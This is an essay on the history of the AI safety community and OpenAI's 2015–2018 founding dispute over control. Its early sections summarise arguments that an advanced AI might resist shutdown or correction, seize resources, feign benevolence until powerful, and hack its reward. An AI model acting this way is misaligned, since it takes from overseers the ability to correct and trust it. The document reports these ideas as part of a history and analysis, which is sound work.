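# The AI safety community inside US frontier labs: its origins, its beliefs about power, and how outsiders judge its motives

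## Origins of the concern with AI catastrophe

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, online forums and institutes that works to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It began to form in the early 2000s, when few computer scientists treated such a catastrophe as a practical problem. Twenty years later, some of its members were building the technology they feared, as leaders of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Two of these labs, OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021), drew heavily on the network.

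Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Members of the AI safety community often argue about their "timelines", or how soon they expect AGI, and their "p(doom)", or how likely they think it is that AGI will end in catastrophe. Most of them think that probability is high enough to influence their choice of career.

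### How a machine could escape control

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. The process behind it, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement.

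Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, made Good's idea the basis of an organisation. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues set out the institute's case, beginning with how quickly AI might improve. They argued that an AI that can do AI research makes the next advance easier, though returns may diminish after the easiest gains. They said the net pace was hard to estimate but gave reasons to expect a fast one. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of it. The first system with humanlike research ability could then reach superintelligence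 before anybody had worked out adequate safety measures.

The concern about AI catastrophe assumes that a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have good goals. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system's only final goal might be to count grains of sand or make paperclips, and Bostrom thought such goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will still pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, an agent has a reason to stay in existence, because it cannot pursue its final goal otherwise,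 and to stop others from altering that goal, because it would then work towards something else. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that acquiring resources is another of these intermediate goals.

Together, these claims imply that an AI system could be dangerous without anyone having programmed it to be. A system with a badly chosen goal has reasons to keep its operators from switching it off or correcting it, and to gather energy and materials that people need. Yudkowsky and his co-authors stressed that the danger lies in a system's indifference to people, and dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction. They also warned that, because developers would destroy a system that showed dangerous aims early, such systems might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", which would make good behaviour in testing weak evidence of safety.

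Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together for a wide readership. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction from a seminar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarizes the book's central argument. The argument is that a machine intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and that a system that went through one could bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, and a wide range of goals would give it reason to take that control. An existential catastrophe is therefore "a plausible default outcome", a much weaker claim than a prediction that one will happen.

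Bostrom acknowledged a gap in the argument, which is that orthogonality concerns what is logically possible and leaves open which goals engineers will produce. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), answering a list of premises from Yudkowsky, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to know whether he agreed. Many outsiders probably held a similar view, accepting that a clever machine could be dangerous but unsure why it would be dangerous by default.

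### Why the builder's identity matters

*Superintelligence* also described how AI could give some people power over others. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If an intelligence explosion takes weeks or months, the project that enters it first may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Some readers compared this to the years after 1945 when only the United States had atomic bombs. Others doubted that the bomb had given the United States such an advantage, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army.

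If the claim is right, a careless builder loses control of the system and everybody suffers for it, while a careful and competent builder gets a system that does what the builder wants and that no one can overrule afterwards. Bostrom observed in 2012 that if designers can engineer a system's goals, one can partly predict its behaviour from who will build it and what they will want. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that the values of future civilisations were at stake, and warned of an arms race that might go to "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed".

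This view leads easily to the case for taking part, the argument that cautious people should build frontier AI because others will build it anyway. The 2010 paper made part of this argument, predicting that AI's benefits and the competitive edge it gives would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The institute behind the paper therefore put its main effort into "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it rewrites itself.

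The same premise can support the opposite policy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that these assumptions, which might move the United States to race, also make the race extremely dangerous. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a strong reason to prevent it, by force if necessary. Haste raises the chance of losing control of the system, and a winner with that much power threatens liberal democracy at home. The paper is about states, but its logic also applies fairly well to companies, apart from the use of force.

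Others reject the idea that one AI project could gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo summarised their objection, which he had heard several times, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). They argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. They expect growth to look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading with and stealing from one another, and coalitions forming against whoever leads. Kokotajlo himself argued that one party could still come out on top after a gradual rise.

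This disagreement affects how people interpret the labs. Someone who expects a single project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world has a strong reason to be inside that project, and nearly any compromise that keeps them there may seem worthwhile. Someone who expects many competing projects has more reason to care about laws, standards and alliances.

### Effective altruism and its arithmetic

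Effective altruism (EA) gave many of the people worried by the argument from superintelligence a reason to work on that risk ahead of other causes. EA is a movement that uses evidence and expected value to decide how to do the most good. The expected value of an outcome is its probability multiplied by how good or bad it would be.

*Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's critical history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), retells a calculation that William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, published in 2013. The calculation compares two choices for a graduate: working for a charity, or taking a lucrative and morally ambiguous job and giving the money away. The donor pays for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, which produces 2 × 10 = 20 units of good. The charity worker produces 1 unit, but half of that would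 have happened anyway, leaving 0.5. The donor therefore does 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good. MacAskill regarded his estimates as conservative. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and the result depends entirely on them.

The method gives large numbers when applied to extinction. With eight billion people alive, a hypothetical project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. But the one-in-a-million figure is hard to estimate because there is no series of past cases to base it on, and if the guess is ten times too high, so is the project's estimated value.

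EA's founders also developed a test for choosing among causes, which gives priority to problems that are large in scale, tractable (possible to reduce for relatively little time or money) and neglected by others. In a 2018 talk, MacAskill named global health, factory farming and existential risks as causes that scored unusually well. The existential risks included AI, pandemics and nuclear war. AI easily met the test for scale, given the premises, and for neglectedness, since hardly anyone worked on it. Tractability was harder to show because nobody knew how to build the dangerous system, so nobody could test a remedy on one.

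MacAskill's example was not about AI, but its reasoning matters to the history of the labs. A generation of idealistic graduates learned from it that they could do more good in a morally compromised position than in a clean one, if the position gave them resources and they used those resources well.

### How the concern spread

The ideas first spread through blogs. The economist Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the initial content of LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the rationalist community. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary chronology, lists the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key early funders. The community had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the community's culture further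 back, to cybernetics.

Concern about AI catastrophe gained respectability through conferences. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 a landmark, and the Asilomar meeting of January 2017 produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had also opened by then. Still, much of the field developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

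Major funding for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their fortune. In 2011 it formed a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had started in 2007. That partnership became Open Philanthropy, which made AI safety a focus area in 2016. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, added a second source of funding when he launched his Future Fund in early 2022.

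| Year | Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Timelines Wiki |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million | Timelines Wiki |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years | Timelines Wiki |
| 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Various causes, a large part AI safety | $15–20 million | Timelines Wiki |
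| 2021 and 2022 | EA-aligned funders together | AI safety research | Over $100 million in each year | Hao |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | EA causes, AI among them | Planned: $100 million to $1 billion | Hao |

The annual totals are rough because they rest partly on estimates compiled by a member of the EA community. The average over the seven years before 2021 was less than half as much. In 2017 the largest funder in the field gave eight times as much to a company that was building advanced AI as to the institute that had warned against it the longest. Money from the movement also went into the labs as investment. In 2022 a team from FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research led a large funding round for Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to twenty-five years in prison for fraud.

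People followed the same path as the money. Hao reports that EA and AI safety forums encouraged readers to take jobs at the major labs, especially those that seemed to have too few safety watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. As the community grew, its members filled jobs at Anthropic and replaced the safety staff who had left OpenAI for Anthropic.

Machine-learning researchers needed problems to work on before they would take such a job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, gave them five, which can be illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to cross the room faster (negative side effects) or hide dirt to collect its reward for a clean floor (reward hacking). It should learn what its owner wants even though the owner can check only a little of its work (scalable oversight). It should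 try new methods without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and it should behave sensibly in a building unlike the one where it trained (robustness to distributional shift).

Researchers could find the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* interesting without believing in an intelligence explosion. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) points out that these problems still resemble older ideas: side effects recall Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking recalls Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight is a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. *Concrete Problems* also changed where the work had to happen, because experiments, unlike philosophy, called for the best available models, and those were increasingly inside companies.

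### Persuaded by argument, persuaded by scale

Yudkowsky wanted to build advanced AI before he came to fear it. The Singularity Institute stated its mission in early tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It kept this wording until 2006 and changed it in 2007, after which its emphasis moved towards reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. The idea that well-meaning people should build such an AI first is therefore as old as the community's first organisation. Yudkowsky reached his views by reasoning, at a time when no machine came close to the abilities that concerned him, and later argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction.

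Karnofsky was at first a sceptic, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong that advised against donating to it. He argued, among other things, that developers could build AI as a tool, like a mapping program that works out a route and leaves the driving to the user, and that the institute had neglected this option. In 2016 he wrote publicly that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy's grants followed. OpenAI's first GPT language model appeared only in 2018, so the progress of these models cannot have persuaded him. His reversal is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, since he had argued the other side publicly and at length. It is weaker evidence that he was independent, because he later married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario's sister, and his social world increasingly overlapped with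 the field he funded.

Dario Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that he turned from theoretical physics to biology after his father died of an illness in 2006, when Amodei was in his early twenties. Within four years, a new treatment had turned the disease from about 50% fatal to 95% curable. As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, Amodei studied proteins in and around tumours and concluded that the complexity of biology was "beyond human scale" and would take hundreds or thousands of researchers to understand. AI seemed to him the only technology that could do the work of so many people. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, where the researcher Andrew Ng had a budget of $100 million.

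By this account, Amodei wanted powerful AI before he warned about it. He said he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as models came closer to being powerful. He gave the interview in a year when opponents were calling him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down. The story of his father helps him answer that charge, which is a reason for some caution. But a former partner and several colleagues confirmed parts of the account, and his career moves are on record.

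Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, belongs in the same group. In 2012 he helped build AlexNet, an image-recognition system that beat its rivals by training a large neural network on many labelled pictures. Over the next decade, networks grew larger and the gains increased. In 2023 he became joint head of an OpenAI team tasked with controlling superintelligence.

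Paul Christiano fits neither description neatly. He trained in theoretical computer science, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked on alignment at OpenAI and left around the start of 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center. Kokotajlo notes that people who reject the idea of one project suddenly taking over the world often cite him. Christiano's example suggests that people can devote their careers to the danger without expecting one project to take over.

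In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that required new insight rather than faster hardware. Language models later improved in large part because of more computing power and data, which makes that guess look poor. According to Hao, the leap from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 spread the belief in the community that the danger from AI was more urgent than ever.

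People's reasons for worrying about AI affected what they should do about it. Those persuaded by philosophical arguments can work on the problem with pen and paper, and may well want nobody to build larger models, while those persuaded by the scaling of models need large models to study. Hao reports that several of OpenAI's most valuable techniques began as safety projects of this second kind. They include scaling laws, which predict how performance rises with size, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Yudkowsky's group had suggested in 2010 that an AI might learn human values by watching people and asking them questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came closest to this idea, and it also helped turn language models into products.

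### The community as an object of study

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines from outside how the AI safety network develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. It covers online community-building (web forums and career advising), AI forecasting, safety research papers and prize competitions. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the study as an ethnography. Ahmed presented it in progress at Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, alongside a companion project on how people in alignment work.

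The paper's central finding is that overlapping groups interested in EA, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Building the community and producing the knowledge reinforce each other. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk, joins a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas keep reaching public debate even when critics attack them. The paper concludes that outsiders who want to evaluate the community's claims about AI need to understand the culture that combines those claims with moral convictions.

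The study explains how such a belief could spread and survive, but does not settle whether it is true. It also cannot show how many people at the labs think this way, because the researchers chose sites where the community is most visible. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an informal set of 17 interviews with people in the field, found more disagreement than an outsider might expect. Its author warns that the sample is not representative and that everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

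Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to sort them into AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. These figures support the view that the safety community is insular, but ethics researchers kept to themselves nearly as much, with 68.2% of their collaborations inside their own field, against 73.5% for safety researchers.

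Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations openly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, but it suggests that researchers who are candid about their doubts may still seldom have outsiders check their results.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who studied EA's philanthropy in three areas including AI safety, found that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how its members justify what they do. This matters for power because, if catastrophe is likely and only a few people understand it, it is natural for those few to think they should be present when decisions are made.

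### Three readings of motive

Outsiders have drawn very different conclusions from this history. Hao writes that both those who feared AI and those who wanted to accelerate it claimed a moral authority to keep its development in their own hands. A defender would reply that anyone who believed in the danger and had the skill to reduce it would be wrong to stay away. Both descriptions fit the same conduct, and Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence helps explain why. Money, talent and political influence are useful to people, as to machines, for nearly any purpose, so the fact that a lab gathers them is almost no evidence of what it wants them for.

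We learn more from actions through which people lose money, position or allies, and from private records, where they have less reason to keep up appearances.

If the leaders of these labs sincerely believe what they say, they should sometimes act against their own interests. They should delay a profitable product, support rules that bind their own company as tightly as its rivals, and give outsiders the power to overrule them. Their private messages should match their speeches. They should also accept losing influence when the danger requires it, which is probably the hardest test for people who think the world needs them at the frontier.

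If AI labs promote safety out of self-interest, we would expect them to talk about it most when doing so requires little sacrifice or helps them recruit staff, flatter regulators or burden competitors. We would also expect them to weaken their commitments as soon as keeping them requires a sacrifice, and leaks or court records to show people discussing safety as a tactic. Any sacrifice a lab did make would need some hidden return, such as a reputation worth more than the contract it gave up.

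People can also hold a belief sincerely while their interests bias it. They would not be lying, so their private documents would match their public ones, and some might make real financial sacrifices. The bias would show in the direction of their judgements. Whenever the evidence was unclear, they would conclude that safety required their company to stay in the race, raise more capital or keep control, and whenever they revised an old promise, they would argue honestly that the new position was safer. A single decision can hardly reveal this bias, because any one of those arguments may be right. Detecting it requires examining decisions over several years and checking whether the people making them ever reached a conclusion that went against the company's interests.

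## OpenAI's founding and the 2017 dispute over control

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk and made the case for taking part in AI development. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk was the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of a lawsuit Musk later brought.

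Altman proposed to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. He thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. He also said the project would obey and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied that evening that the idea was probably worth a conversation. A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, because a future with widely distributed power seemed safest.

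Altman wrote this email privately, before OpenAI had a public image to protect, so it is good evidence that beating Google was part of the plan from the start. It is weaker evidence of how much he feared catastrophe, because he was also pitching the project to a wealthy potential funder and could have written the same email if he simply wanted to lead the field.

### The fear of Google and DeepMind

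Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Musk worried that Hassabis could use AGI to make himself a dictator, and Musk's OpenAI co-founders later wrote that they shared this worry. The worry makes most sense to someone who expects the first AGI to give whoever controls it what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. OpenAI published this and other emails in December 2024 in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

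The founders' first safeguard was a nonprofit with a small board. In November 2015 Altman proposed that he, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever sit on the board and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected that the structure made people's incentives less clear, and suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit. He also wanted OpenAI to be independent of Y Combinator. The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December.

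Openness looked like a second safeguard, since a lab that publishes its work cannot easily keep a lead. But in an email included in an earlier post (OpenAI, March 2024), Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". Both men had therefore accepted that OpenAI might one day hold knowledge that others lacked, which made it more important who controlled the lab.

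### The need for computing power

In early 2016 Sutskever thought that progress depended mainly on ideas from excellent researchers, and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment already used more than a thousand processor cores, even for a simplified one-on-one version. Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, so a lab now needed a cluster ten to a hundred times larger than before to compete.

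A month later he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

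Sutskever thought that within about four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, if somebody had the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. He wanted OpenAI to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage" and saw a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". For people with those expectations, an argument about shares and board seats was also about who would control AGI within the decade.

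The nonprofit could not pay for this. In 2015 Musk had told Altman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, saying that anything near the $100 million they had planned would sound hopeless. He had offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The figure given at the later trial for Musk's gifts was $38 million.

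Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted after a meeting on 13 July 2017 that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a plan in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unknown later date. On 11 August the Dota system beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches, and Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step.

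### Musk's terms

The founders negotiated for about six weeks. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm about holding 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI says Musk also insisted on being chief executive and told his co-founders he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Musk emailed his plan for the board on 13 September. His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to twelve or perhaps sixteen people as investors and independent directors joined. With sixteen directors, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they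 had invited onto the board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

The plan was less generous than it sounds, because Musk's majority would have shrunk only if he let it. He would have had the right to appoint four of the first seven directors. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a candidate. The other three founders could also have blocked Musk's candidates, but that would have left his majority in place.

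Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The founders loosely called this a "B-corp". The registration is the strongest evidence that Musk accepted a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or notes.

### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September, after nearly accepting Musk's terms, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that they had kept quiet about serious concerns because they feared losing both men as partners. They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

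Musk told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that he did not want to control the final AGI. They doubted he would give up control when the time came, because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk also argued that being able to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so threatening to resign would give them little leverage.

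They then wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk was worried Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could design one that ruled this out. The argument holds even if Musk was honest about his intentions, since he might later change his mind.

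Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They praised him as a counterbalance to Musk and said he had stood his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had not. But they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system tries to minimise. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

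They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their decisions, and that they had not pressed the issue of control because their equity seemed good enough.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could leave to start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI's version of the thread dates Altman's reply to the same day, while Internal Tech Emails dates it to the following morning.

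The email is strong evidence that Sutskever and Brockman sincerely worried about concentrated power, because they raised the issue in private, admitted a selfish motive and risked their largest source of money. Musk did withhold funds during the dispute, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

### Brockman's journal and Musk's exit

According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis passed on in early October what Musk meant by a commitment. He wanted two more board seats, a promise that Sutskever and Brockman would not quit for some time, and an agreement that they would not recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Sutskever and Brockman never accepted these terms.

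Brockman explained why in his private journal on 6 November, writing that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He admitted that the "true answer" was that they wanted Musk out. He expected that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. But he also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". Sutskever felt that they should not force Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work.

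By Brockman's account, Musk was discouraged about donors. He had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, and he predicted that people would be scared off when they heard OpenAI needed $10 billion. He began to argue that OpenAI should merge with Tesla, which had the money. Brockman's first choice was a B-corp with a suitable control structure, followed by a well-funded nonprofit, and then leaving to start something new.

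On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He soon forwarded and endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", though he thought the chance of counterbalancing Google would still be small. The team refused. Musk resigned as co-chair in February and told the staff at a farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. By OpenAI's account, he also encouraged them to follow their own path to raising billions. That December he put the probability of OpenAI mattering beside Google without a dramatic change at 0%.

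### Why nobody gave up their own claim

All the parties to the dispute distrusted concentrated power and wanted a say in who held it. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, then asked for a majority of its shares, an initial majority on its board and the role of CEO. Sutskever and Brockman refused him to prevent a dictatorship, but six weeks later Brockman wrote in his journal about their "great position of power" and how quickly it could go away. Altman defended limits on Musk while seeking to become CEO himself.

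Part of the explanation is that each man knew his own intentions but had to guess at the others'. Musk's long experience of running companies may well have convinced him that his control was the safe option. OpenAI says that he wanted full control because he had been "burned" by not having it, and that he surprised his co-founders by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI is his opponent in court, so its claims deserve some caution, but his own email about the board makes clear that he wanted control at first.

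The founders' belief that the first builder of AGI would set the terms also made it hard to step aside, since leaving meant handing that power to a rival. On that view, giving up control was responsible only if the people who received it were more trustworthy, and by autumn 2017 these four no longer trusted one another enough. Ambition would have led them to behave in much the same way. But ambition alone does not easily explain why Sutskever and Brockman offered to make themselves easy to fire, or why Musk left without any shares and, according to OpenAI, later declined them several times.

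### The Charter and the capped profit

Replying to Musk on 31 January 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should do its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and refuse to destroy the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI publicly promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said its primary duty was to humanity. It also made the case for taking part in AI development an official principle of the lab, by stating that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

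The Charter's most unusual clause committed OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, and came close to building AGI first. In principle, that project could have been DeepMind. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

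A company that kept this promise would give up its market position. But the promise bound OpenAI only loosely, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. The founders had just spent two years describing the leading rival as a possible source of dictatorship, so it is hard to imagine them judging that it qualified.

OpenAI still needed money. In December 2018 the lab, which Altman had proposed as an alternative to Google, was still using Google's computers, and Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move to Microsoft's. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment,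 so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

The company's agreements with investors and employees put its duty to the Charter ahead of their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to a draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI later published, the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it.

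The design answered part of the objection in "Honest Thoughts", since no single investor could take control by buying shares. But it depended on directors being willing to overrule investors. The cap was also so high that it would redirect profits only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Until then, investors had the usual reasons to want fast growth.

### The lawsuit

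Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024, and in August filed the federal case that later went to trial. He accused them of stealing a charity by turning his donations into a money-making business, and accused Microsoft of helping. Among other things, he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring, which had converted the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

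The lawsuit made most of these papers public, and each side chose which ones to highlight. Musk's lawyers quoted a September 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the fuller notes that OpenAI published, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". But when OpenAI summarised his plan for the board, it quoted his words about initial control and left out the next part, where he said that this would change quickly. Its summary of "Honest Thoughts" in the same post included the criticism of Musk but not the doubts about Altman. Both omitted passages appeared in the full emails below, though OpenAI had blacked out parts of other messages.

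Musk's side treated Brockman's remark about moral bankruptcy as a confession. OpenAI replies that Brockman was rejecting a deception, that nobody carried it out, and that Musk left of his own accord. OpenAI also sent Musk the announcement of the capped-profit company in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive, but it does not settle whether donors should have expected a charity to create such a company.

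Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the emails about the founders' motives "highly suggestive" but refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit entity. Musk's main claim required that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which she considered "a toss-up," according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

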